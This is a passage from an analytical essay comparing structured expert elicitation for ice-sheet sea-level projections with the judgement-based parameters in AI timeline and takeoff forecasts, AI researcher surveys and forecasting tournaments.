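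For example, suppose glaciologists expect known processes to add 10 centimetres, with a standard deviation of 5. Someone then proposes a mechanism that would add another 60, and the experts give it a 30% chance of being real. Their average estimate rises to 28 centimetres, and the standard deviation rises to √(5² + 0.3 × 0.7 × 60²), or about 28, more than five times its original value. If later experiments lead the experts to lower that chance to 5%, the average falls to 13 and the standard deviation to 14. The range is then half as wide, but still almost three times as wide as before the mechanism was proposed.

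The name is a little unfair, since the wider range is the better one if the mechanism was always a real possibility. Someone who had listed every possibility, with sensible probabilities, would expect new evidence to reduce the variance on average, although a single surprising result could still increase it. A range that keeps widening therefore suggests that the earlier lists were incomplete. The jump in the upper tail between the 2012 and 2018 panels suggests that experts' lists can be incomplete too, not only those built into models.

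Ranges can narrow again. In 2017 the US government's highest planning scenario for 2100 was a rise of 2.5 metres, and in 2022 it lowered this to 2.0 metres based on the IPCC's 2021 report. A planner waiting for the range to settle would have waited through both changes. Kopp and colleagues favour plans that start with cheap, low-regret measures and specify what to do next if the sea reaches certain levels.

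### Is elicited judgement evidence?

Sceptics object that a panel adds nothing to the literature, because the experts have read the modellers' papers and some of them helped write those papers. If 20 glaciologists raise their estimates after reading the same study of ice cliffs, all 20 increases rest on that one study.

The objection is correct that asking experts about Thwaites doesn't produce a new measurement of it. But the classical model averages the experts' distributions, so the range doesn't shrink just because more people agree. If an analyst instead treated each opinion as an independent measurement, the single study would be counted many times, and the pooled range would shrink as the panel grew.

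Analysts risk counting evidence twice when they combine the panel's estimates with other sources. Fuller and colleagues multiplied the probability of the expert range by the probability of the observations, which treats the two as independent evidence. This did little harm because the expert range came mainly from the physics of glacier movement. If a panel had studied the same satellite records, the calculation would count those records twice.

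The main reply to the sceptics is that experts can allow for flaws they know the models have. The model range published in 2007 excluded part of the ice sheets' response, and glaciologists knew this. When experts express their doubt about such a range as a probability, the estimate can include evidence that the models leave out.

Projections made without a formal panel also depend on judgement. The IPCC used judgement when it relabelled the 90% model range as "likely" in 2013, and again when it sorted the four methods by confidence in 2021. Grandey and colleagues used it to choose a weighting. A formal elicitation at least records who judged what and how well they did on the seed questions.

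The precision of the answers is harder to defend. *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions* accepts that elicitation can be valuable when organisers can calibrate the experts against known data, but notes that this is difficult for a process nobody has observed. Seed questions about recent snowfall or glacier speeds can test how well an expert judges familiar uncertainties, but not whether she is right to give cliff collapse a 5% chance instead of 15%. Physicists have been overconfident even about constants they could measure, including the speed of light.

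Le Cozannet and colleagues, whose argument the same study cites, go further and argue that expert knowledge of sea level is compatible with too many probability distributions to justify any one, and they prefer methods that work with bounds. The dispute over the 2012 panel's figure of 84 centimetres supports them, since equally reasonable curves fitted to the same answers gave anything from 70 to about 120 centimetres.

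The 2018 panel is best read as good evidence that informed people consider a very large rise possible, and weaker evidence about its exact probability. The IPCC's treatment fits this reading fairly well. It showed the panel's range where planners would see it, but did not present the percentiles as established probabilities.

### What can be checked before 2100

The outcome for 2100 is more than 70 years away, and a single result won't show whether the panel's probabilities were right, though it could favour one method over another. If emissions stay very high, a sea-level rise of more than a metre is about 25 times as probable under the method that gave it a 51% chance as under the one that gave it 2%. A rise of less than a metre is only twice as probable under the second method as under the first (98% against 49%), so it would be weak evidence against the more pessimistic method.

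The conditions the panel assumed may never arise. Its most striking numbers assume 5 °C of warming by 2100, but Kopp and colleagues place emissions under current policies well below the very high emissions scenario. If the world warms by 3 °C, neither of the panel's two sets of estimates will apply directly.

The panel's estimates for 2050, its first target date, can already be compared with the early part of the record. Fox-Kemper and colleagues report that Greenland and Antarctica together lost about 245 billion tonnes of ice a year in 2000–2009 and 391 billion in 2010–2019. About 362 billion tonnes raise sea level by a millimetre, so the two decades added roughly 1.8 centimetres. If the later rate continued, the total since 2000 would reach about 5 centimetres by 2050. The panel's median at +2 °C was 10 centimetres, with a 90% range of 1 to 27 centimetres. To reach the median, the ice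 sheets would have to lose ice about two and a half times as fast from 2020 to 2050 as they did in the 2010s.

Five centimetres is well inside the range, so the record doesn't contradict the panel's estimates. It doesn't confirm much either, because the experts expected the loss to speed up and the recent rate can't show whether it will. Model projections are also hard to check against early observations. According to *Relative sea level projections constrained by historical trends at tide gauge sites*, the simulations behind the IPCC's 2021 projections did not start from observed rates, so in some of them sea level rises too fast or too slowly from the start. A mismatch in the early years may therefore reflect the starting point rather than the physics.

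Claims about particular processes are easier to test. In the model with a wide melting zone, Thwaites comes loose from the ridges that steady it as early as 2038, and satellites could observe this. If the glacier's remaining ice shelf breaks up, glaciologists will be able to see whether the cliff behind it collapses or, as in the 2024 simulations, thins and stabilises.

The 2018 organisers could have allowed an earlier check by asking for the ice loss up to 2025 as well as 2050. The answers would have shown by now whether the experts who scored well on the seed questions were also better at forecasting the ice sheets, but would not have tested anyone's view of a collapse.

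## Where AI timeline and takeoff models get their judgmental numbers

In the ice-sheet studies, one group wrote the questions and another answered them. In AI forecasting, the same few people usually build the model, choose its inputs and then adjust the result. They use data where they can, mainly on computing power and AI test results, and set the remaining parameters by judgment.

| Model | Inputs mostly from data | Inputs mostly from judgement |
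|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors (Ajeya Cotra, 2020) | Past growth in computing power and software efficiency | How much computation it takes to train an AI as capable as a person |
| Full takeoff model (Tom Davidson, 2023) | The same, plus past returns on research | The same requirement, and how much further AI must improve to go from doing a fifth of research tasks to doing all of them |
| AI 2027 timelines forecast (April 2025) | The length of coding tasks that AI can complete | The length at which AI could replace programmers, and how sharply growth speeds up |
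| AI Futures Model (August 2026 version) | Task lengths, computing power, AI companies' revenue | How much AI speeds up programmers now, how fast that is rising, and how quickly AI gets better at choosing experiments |

### Biological anchors and the first takeoff model

Cotra used the human brain as a guide to how much computation it would take to train an AI as capable as a person, and then estimated when a developer would have that much. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a post by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives her median estimate as 2050.

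Cotra measured progress in effective compute, which is the computation used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If new software reaches the same performance with half the computation, effective compute doubles. Researchers can measure past growth in both factors, but she had to judge how much effective compute it would take to match a person. She considered several comparisons, from the computation a brain performs in one lifetime to all the computation in evolution, and decided how much weight to give each.

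These comparisons differ by many factors of ten. If effective compute grows tenfold every two years, each extra factor of ten in the compute required makes the forecast date two years later. Two people who agree on every measurement can therefore make forecasts that are decades apart.

Davidson kept this kind of requirement but also accounted for AI speeding up AI research. He divided software and hardware research into many tasks and estimated how much more effective compute AI would need to do all of them than to do 20%. He had to estimate this gap because AI had not yet crossed it. If the gap were a factor of 10,000 and effective compute grew tenfold a year, the transition would take four years without any acceleration. With a gap of 100, it would take two.

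With Davidson's settings, the model predicted human-level AI in 2040. Computing power and software then improved faster than he had expected, and *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* reports that updating these inputs moves the median to the late 2020s or early 2030s. Even for the inputs based on data, Davidson had to judge how long past growth would continue.

### AI 2027 and the shape of a curve

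In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. A technical supplement forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that could do an AI company's programming far faster and more cheaply than its staff. Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic were the main forecasters.

The forecasters' simpler method started from measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR gives them software tasks and records how long the same tasks take skilled people. A system's 80% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. The forecasters set the current horizon at 15 minutes and its current doubling time at 4.5 months.

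The date depended largely on two judgements, the horizon at which AI would count as a superhuman coder and the shape of the curve. For the horizon, Jurkovic chose 1.5 months of work, while Lifland chose 10 years because METR's tasks are tidier than real work. For the curve, each forecaster gave a probability of roughly 40% to a constant doubling time and about the same to a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

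With a first doubling time *T* and a shortening of 10%, *n* doublings take

*T* × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)/0.1

months. Counting 167 working hours to a month, it takes about 10 doublings to get from 15 minutes to 1.5 months, and about 16 to get to 10 years. Before any allowance for AI speeding up research, the waiting times are as follows.

| Required horizon | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
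|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years (Lifland) | 73 months | 37 months |

The forecasters' disagreement about the required horizon shifts the forecast date by more than two years on the constant curve, but by only about eight months on the other curve, because its late doublings take so little time. As *n* grows, the formula approaches *T*/0.1, or 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite before the end of 2029 whatever the starting point.

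### titotal's criticism and Lifland's reply

A computational physicist who writes under the name titotal worked through the forecast's code and published a long criticism in June 2025. One of the main objections was to that last property of the curve. When a Reddit user replaced the 15-minute starting horizon with 15 nanoseconds, the most likely arrival date was still 2026, although the median moved to 2035. A forecast based on measured ability should change much more when nearly all of that ability is removed.

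titotal also objected that the forecasters had left two important inputs without error bars. They gave the doubling time an 80% range of 2.5 to 9 months, but every simulation used exactly 15 minutes for the starting horizon and exactly 10% for the shortening. The support for 10% was an intuition that getting from one-week tasks to one-year tasks might be about twice as easy as getting from one-hour tasks to one-week tasks. Each step is about six doublings, and 0.9 to the sixth power is roughly a half, so the figure matches the intuition. But the intuition could as easily have suggested 5% or 15%.

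METR's 11 data points could not determine the shape of the trend in AI time horizons. titotal fitted two accelerating curves to them, each with three parameters, and both fitted about equally well. By 2030, one curve gave an infinite horizon and the other gave a horizon of a few months.

The formula for AI's effect on research speed also had a problem, since it implied that progress in early 2025 was already 66% faster than in 2022, while Jurkovic's own estimate was 3 to 30%. The forecasters' second, preferred method began with the date when AI would match the best human score on a set of research engineering tasks. The write-up showed a curve fitted to past scores, but the simulations used dates each forecaster had chosen. Lifland's 80% range was September 2025 to January 2031, while the fitted curve gave roughly early 2026 to early 2027.

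Lifland replied, partly on behalf of his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo, that titotal had found real mistakes, and offered a $500 bounty for them. He agreed that a widely shared graph did not represent the model's typical output, that the write-up should have explained the judgmental adjustments, and that the choice of superexponential curve was "fairly arbitrary". But he found titotal's alternative curve less plausible. He also argued that forecasters should include important effects even where data are lacking, and should adjust a fitted curve when they know something it leaves out. He thought the forecast was the least bad one available and that publishing it let other people criticise it.

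Lifland is right to include unmeasured effects, because leaving out the acceleration of research would also have been a judgement, and a poor one, as it was when ice-sheet modellers left out fast-moving ice. But titotal is right about the error bars. A figure of 10% picked by intuition is uncertain, and entering it as a fixed value makes the simulated range too narrow. Lifland had already let this number vary in an updated version. He later accepted that he had probably tuned parameters towards his existing beliefs to some extent, and that having so many free parameters was a reason for distrust.

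The group's next model put the median for full coding automation 3 to 5 years later. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* attributes this mainly to better modelling of how AI speeds up research before coding is fully automated, one of the parts titotal had criticised. New data mattered less. Since then, events have moved closer to the original scenario. In August 2026 the group estimated that progress was running at 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. This reflects well on the forecasters' general judgement, but it doesn't show that they chose the right curve.

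### The AI Futures Model

The new model, first published in December 2025, has three stages. In the first, AI takes over coding. Its milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. In the second, AI catches up with the best people in "research taste", the skill of choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. In the third, AI improves itself without needing human researchers.

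*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* acknowledges that only some of its parameter values come from data and that the rest are "intuitive guesses". The original version derived its date for the Automated Coder from METR's time horizons, so someone had to decide what horizon would be enough. Early in 2026 Kokotajlo cut his median for the required horizon from three years of work to one. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the cut to how impressive Anthropic's new model, Opus 4.6, was. Dividing the requirement by three removes about 1.6 doublings, which brings the date forward by about six months if the doubling time is four months. An expert can reasonably learn from trying a new system, but nobody else can check how much one good impression should change the estimate.

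The important judgement for the takeoff is how fast research taste improves. If it improves fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding good ideas, progress accelerates even without more computing power or better coding. The probability of this was 38% with Lifland's early settings. In August 2026 his median for the rate of improvement was 2.3 in the model's units. He had raised it from 2.1 because of an unpublished evaluation by P-Zero Research. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, chose 2.69, and Kokotajlo chose 3.

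The model has 33 parameters, so it is hard for an outsider to see which ones matter. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes a version with eight. Its median date for automating more than 99% of AI research was late 2032. The simpler model requires fewer guesses, but its date depends partly on leaving out full coding automation and superhuman research taste, the two developments behind the larger model's fast scenarios.

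### A forecast with three parameters

By August 2026 the group had become dissatisfied with time horizons because no one could say what horizon an Automated Coder would have, or even whether it would be finite. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two other ways to estimate the date. One extrapolates the growth in the leading AI company's revenue. The other, which the three prefer, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI help speeds up software engineers.

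An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the useful quantity is uplift minus 1, the extra speed. The simplest version of the method assumes that this quantity doubles at regular intervals. If *U* is the uplift now, *A* is the uplift at full coding automation and *D* is the doubling time, the wait is

*D* × log₂[(*A* − 1)/(*U* − 1)]

Kokotajlo's medians were an uplift of 2 now, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 at full automation. The extra speed, which is the uplift minus 1, must therefore grow from 1 to 19. That requires log₂(19), or about 4.25, doublings, which take about 21 months and put full automation in May 2028. The table changes one input at a time.

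| Input changed | Wait from August 2026 | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 months | May 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 months | November 2027 |
| Present uplift of 4 | 13 months | September 2027 |
| Present uplift of 1.2 | 33 months | May 2029 |
| Present uplift of 1.04 | 44 months | April 2030 |
| Uplift of 32 at full automation | 25 months | September 2028 |

The uplift at full automation is the hardest of the three to observe, but it matters least. Kokotajlo chose 20 because he and his colleagues thought the full model's median of 32 was somewhat too high, and using 32 instead would add less than four months. This is an advantage over time horizons, where the forecasters had disagreed by a factor of 80 about the requirement. The present uplift matters much more, especially when it is close to 1. At 1.04 the extra speed is only 0.04, which must double almost nine times to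 reach the 19 that corresponds to an uplift of 20.

Differences in the inputs can also offset each other. A present uplift of 1.2 combined with a doubling time of 3.5 months gives 23 months, close to Kokotajlo's result. Someone who agrees with his date may therefore disagree with almost all of his inputs.

### Where the uplift estimates come from

Present uplift is measurable in principle, and METR (2026) tried to measure it with an experiment comparing developers' speed with and without AI. METR estimated an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2 but considers the estimate unreliable. More developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and AI probably helped these developers most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who volunteered. Some participants ran several AI agents at once, so the time they spent on each task was hard to record.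 Kokotajlo therefore treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound.

At the high end, Anthropic's employees reported an average uplift of 4 in an April 2026 survey about a new model, Mythos Preview. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, privately estimated 1.7 for all AI research work, including parts where AI helps less than it does with coding. Kokotajlo weighed these figures in his head and arrived at 2.

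The results of such surveys depend heavily on wording. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how AI had affected their work. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question. People may use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, which raises their speed more than the value of what they produce. With Kokotajlo's other medians in the formula, an uplift of 3 gives a wait of 16 months and an uplift of 1.4 gives 28 months, so the choice between two reasonable questions can move the forecast by a year.

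METR (2026) reviewed an earlier staff survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports and found that it provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR added that its own research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to estimate how much coding agents raise researchers' productivity without relying on self-reports. He used Anthropic's disclosure that its contributors were merging 8 times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Under standard economic assumptions, and assuming the code was as good and as concise as before, he concluded that coding agents alone had made researchers more than twice as productive. But he based one input on what people he asked found reasonable, and he notes that others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

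The doubling time has a weaker basis. Lifland and colleagues compared the uplift of 1.25 that Anthropic staff gave for a model released in September 2025 with the uplift of 4 that staff gave for Mythos Preview, released in April 2026. The extra speed, which is the uplift minus 1, rose from 0.25 to 3 over what they counted as seven months. That is a factor of 12, or about 3.6 doublings, which gives a doubling time of 2 months. They raised this to about 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was unusually good for its date.

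They argue that employees probably exaggerate, but that this won't distort the doubling time unless the exaggeration has been growing. This is true if staff inflate their extra speed by a constant proportion. But the two figures aren't comparable for other reasons. The first is a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, and the second is a geometric mean from a different survey. The doubling time is also very sensitive to the first figure. If that figure had been 1.5 instead of 1.25, the extra speed would have grown only sixfold, and the same correction would give a doubling time of almost 5 months.

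Kokotajlo did choose 5 months, but for another reason. He partly deferred to Lifland and Greenblatt, who felt that the doubling time was longer than the surveys implied.

Of these inputs, present uplift is the one where better evidence could most easily settle the disagreement. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes it as a tractable crux. Proof of a much higher uplift would substantially shorten its author's timelines, and some people at Anthropic would probably lengthen theirs if uplift turned out to be much lower.

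### Three forecasters with one model

In August 2026, each of the three authors entered his own parameters into the full model, chose how to weight the three methods of predicting when the Automated Coder will arrive, and then adjusted the output. Their forecasts assume that development goes as fast as technically feasible.

| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
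| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The medians differ by a little over two years, and the 90th percentiles by 40 years. All three men know the same evidence and use the same equations, so the differences come entirely from their judgements.

Forecasters make some of those judgements after the model has run. Lifland moves his dates later to allow for mistakes in the model and for shortages of training data. He made a similar adjustment in 2025, moving a model median of December 2028 to 2030, and he thinks it served him well. Halstead thought the model's 70% probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was too high and reduced it to 60%. He also gave a 25% chance to a rule that the takeoff must last at least six months, to allow for unknown bottlenecks.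 These corrections have the same purpose as the IPCC's decision to call a 90% model range merely "likely". They also have the same weakness, because nothing in the model or the data determines how large they should be.

Kokotajlo adjusted his result very little, partly because the three methods gave him similar dates. He had guessed the inputs without working out the answers first, so he took the agreement as a reason for more confidence. The agreement is some evidence, but the methods are less independent than they look because the same person chose the inputs for all three, with the same expectations about AI. For the revenue method, he and his colleagues had to guess what revenue would correspond to an Automated Coder, and they assumed growth of 5 to 7 times a year although Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its forecasters may have been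 subconsciously biased towards their existing views. They tried not to look at results while setting parameters, but Lifland saw the output of the simple uplift model before he set his.

The August post also clarified the question. The group's earlier published materials had implied that the forecasts allowed for deliberate slowdowns, such as government intervention, but some forecasters had assumed there would be none. As a result, the forecasters had not all been answering the same question, like the glaciologists in 2018 who gave different meanings to "discharge".

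### The November 2026 revision

Less than three months later, the group moved its forecasts sharply earlier, mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on model performance, computing power and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

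Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. To explain that lower figure, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

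A faster rate doesn't show what caused it, and METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation, but thought other factors had probably played a larger part in late 2025. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, are one plausible factor. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to these models.

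Readers can't check the 80% because Anthropic used its right to remove confidential information. METR reports that the removed material included most of the evidence it had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) attributes the doubling to the judgement of most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment, so the group with the best access was not unanimous.

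In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) combined the two estimates and concluded that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. This is close to 2 to the power of 0.8, or 1.74. With METR's lower and upper values of 1.3 and 3, the same calculation gives about 1.2 and 2.4. If AI accounts for half of the acceleration instead of 80%, a doubling gives 1.4.

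The lower figures would have surprised few people. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 this year. But in August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had put the probability of a speedup as large as 1.7 by November at less than 4%.

The forecasters used several simple extrapolations to estimate when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive, defined as the point at which a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than only on the best human ones. Extending the recent improvement in research taste gave July or September 2027. Extending the share of tasks that Anthropic had automated gave late 2027, and extending employees' reports of their own uplift gave mid-2028.

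They also filtered the full model, leaving its parameter distributions unchanged but discarding every simulation that did not match a speedup of 1.7 in November 2026. The median date in the remaining simulations was February 2027. When they also required a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates moved later, because growth between May and November was slower than in most of the simulations they had kept before.

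This resembles the probabilistic inversion that climate researchers used to adjust an Antarctic model, and it has the same weakness. If METR's 80% is too high, the filter carries the error into every parameter. The method also assumes that the equations are right and only the parameters need to change. When more than 96% of a model's runs fail to match an estimate, there is reason to suspect the equations, and the few surviving runs may match for the wrong reason. Lifland and colleagues looked for such errors but reached no strong conclusions. They also warned that they had published quickly and might have made modelling mistakes, though they thought these were very unlikely to change the main result.

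All the authors now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. The authors also give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Many things influenced the change, but they consider the METR report the most important.

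### From faster progress to faster researchers

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses the public report to estimate how much AI must be speeding up researchers. The estimate shows how a few assumptions can turn one judgmental number into a much larger one. Cotra now works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

Effective compute grows through better software and more training compute. If each normally supplies half of the growth and AI speeds up only software, software must improve 3 times as fast to double overall growth, because its contribution must rise from 0.5 to 1.5 units. If software normally supplies two thirds, it must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about METR's figures.

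Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra uses a standard economic formula and assumes that labour and experimental computing power matter equally, which makes software progress proportional to the square root of each. If computing power stays fixed, making software progress 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. She raises this to about 10 times because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, leaving harder ones.

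Anthropic staff informally report an uplift of about 12, and Cotra finds the match surprisingly good. But the result depends heavily on the square root. Tripling progress would take 9 times as much labour if progress depends on labour to the power of 0.5, but about 16 times as much with a power of 0.4 and about 6 times with a power of 0.6. Cotra describes the result as very uncertain, and the agreement with self-reports is weak support because METR has repeatedly found such reports hard to trust.

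### How this differs from structured expert judgement

Like the glaciologists, the AI forecasters express uncertainty as probability distributions, but nobody tests the forecasters before using their answers. The August forecasts involved no seed questions and no scores for statistical accuracy or informativeness. Each forecaster instead weighted the three methods according to his own opinion of them. Kokotajlo's 90th percentile is 2030 and Lifland's is 2070, and there is no measured evidence about which of the two judges his own uncertainty better.

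The AI forecasters are also their own analysts. The 2018 glaciologists first answered without knowing how their numbers would affect the pooled result. But Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead helped write the equations, can see how each parameter affects the date, and can change the date afterwards. People can work this way honestly, but they can't easily show that their conclusion didn't influence their inputs.

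Kokotajlo's and Lifland's answers are less independent than those of an expert panel. Kokotajlo partly deferred to Lifland when estimating the doubling time, so averaging their estimates would count Lifland's view more than once. Deferring to a well-informed colleague is sensible for someone who wants the best estimate, but the organisers of an elicitation would want Kokotajlo's own number first and would combine the answers themselves.

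Another difference is that the glaciologists estimated centimetres of sea level, whereas the AI forecasters often estimate abstract parameters directly, such as the rate at which research taste improves. Moving to coding uplift helped here, because engineers have some experience of it and researchers can try to measure it.

The informal practice has advantages. Anyone can change a parameter on the AI Futures Model's website and see the new date, but a reader who disagrees with the 2018 ice-sheet panel can't rerun it with different experts. The AI forecasters also explain their reasons at length. They revised their numbers within a week of METR's report, while reconvening 22 glaciologists would have taken months.

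METR's estimated speedup of 1.7 lies above the 95th percentile of all three forecasters' models. This one miss isn't enough to supply the missing test of calibration, because even a well-calibrated forecaster will occasionally miss by that much. The speedup would also make a poor seed question, because its "true value" depends on METR's own guess of 80%.

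## How AI experts and forecasters have been questioned and scored

Thousands of AI researchers and hundreds of experienced forecasters, most of whom have never built a takeoff model, have also given dates and probabilities for AI progress. Hardly any of them took a calibration test first. But AI has advanced so quickly since 2022 that anyone can already check some of their answers, whereas the glaciologists' main forecasts are for 2100.

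### Surveys of AI researchers

The largest exercise is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. The research group AI Impacts ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 among people who had published at leading AI conferences. Thousands of people responded in 2023 and more than 1,000 in 2024. Each person fills in a questionnaire once, nobody scores the answers, and all answers get equal weight.

*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) uses the 2023 data to show that the answers depend heavily on the wording. Half the respondents gave the number of years until a milestone had a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of arriving, and the other half gave the probability that it would arrive within a stated number of years. The survey also described full automation in two ways, as the point when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and as the point when the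 same is true of every occupation.

| Milestone | Median wait for a 50% chance | Median probability within a stated time |
|---|---|---|
| Every task | 20 years | 30% within 20 years, 50% within 40 |
| Every occupation | 70 years | 2% within 20 years, 10% within 50 |

When the question was about tasks, asking for a probability instead of a date doubled the estimated time until machines had a 50% chance of doing them all. Asking about occupations instead of tasks added 50 years to the estimate. That 50-year gap is hard to justify, because occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. Perhaps people picture a surgeon when asked about occupations and a list of surgical procedures when asked about tasks.

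The analysts then fitted a curve to each person's three answers. They used a gamma distribution, which has only two adjustable parameters and so usually cannot pass through all three points. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski found that using curves that fit everyone's answers exactly barely changes the pooled result.

How the forecasts are pooled matters more. Earlier analysts averaged everyone's probabilities for each year, which is equivalent to averaging their probability densities with equal weights. Adamczewski instead combined the task and occupation questions and took the median probability for each year.

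| Version of the 2023 result | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task, average probability | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Every occupation, average probability | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both combined, median probability | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

One set of answers thus supports a headline date of 2047, 2073 or 2110. Other writers have mostly repeated 2047. Adamczewski has little confidence that the median is better than the average, and chose the median partly for convenience. Averaging the dates themselves does not work because a few respondents entered enormous numbers, which raised the mean wait for a 50% chance of automating every occupation to 784,000 years.

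None of these versions shows how far apart the respondents were. The middle half of their probabilities for full automation by 2048 ranged from 1% to 60%. With a spread that wide, it would help to know which respondents judge uncertainty well, but the survey collected no data that could show this.

### A mathematics problem solved 28 years early

In the December 2024 round, researchers also estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions that the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000. Their median estimate was about 2054, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem on fluid flow, with a computer-checked proof. This was 21 months after the survey round, compared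 with the wait of about 29 years implied by the median. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other open problems.

A median alone doesn't show how surprised the respondents should have been, since someone with a median of 2054 might still have given a 10% chance to 2027. But 2054 is also hard to reconcile with the 2023 round, in which the usual analysis gave an even chance that machines could do every task, including proving theorems, by 2047. It seems unlikely that AI researchers became so much more pessimistic in a single year, so many of them had probably not compared their answers to different questions.

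Todd, who writes about AI and takes part in a forecasting panel, didn't do much better. He was more optimistic than most but gave only a 7% chance that AI would solve such a problem by December 2027. AI was improving fast on hard problems with known answers, but he had expected it to lag further behind on problems that need a new idea.

### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, tried a more demanding format, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). It lasted four months and had 169 participants. Eighty were superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, mostly on politics and economics. The other 89 were experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats and other catastrophic risks. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, a post Hadshar wrote with the institute, describes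 the AI questions.

Participants worked through four stages, revising their forecasts with a team and writing down their reasons. The institute gave prizes for persuasive reasons. For distant questions it used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. This gives them a reason to think hard about a date they may not live to see, but the reward is the same whether the other forecasters are right or wrong.

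| Question | Superforecasters | All experts |
|---|---|---|
| Median date for "advanced AI" | 2060 | 2046 |
| 90% range for that date | 2035–2120 | 2029–2097 |
| Chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists | 1% | 3% |

To count as advanced AI, a single system had to pass four tests, including a two-hour conversation with judges trying to expose it as a machine. As participants discussed the question during the tournament, the spread of the superforecasters' median dates shrank by 38%, while the AI specialists' spread grew by 35%. Only nine AI specialists answered this question, so one or two people could have caused the increase.

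Forecasters did poorly on the early AI questions. When the institute scored the first questions in 2025, superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Superforecasters also expected the largest AI training run at the end of 2024 to cost $35 million. One team had suggested that the recent spending was researchers showing off, and that companies were "about to come to their senses". The research group Epoch AI estimated that the largest run had already cost $60 million in 2023.

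The participants' long-range answers also contradicted each other. In a survey after the tournament, they gave the probability that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year. The experts' median was 16% by 2070 when the question called this "transformative AI", but 10% by 2100 when it described only the growth. Anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100, so the second answer should be at least as high. Superforecasters made the same mistake, with 3.8% and 3%.

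### Putting the forecasts into models

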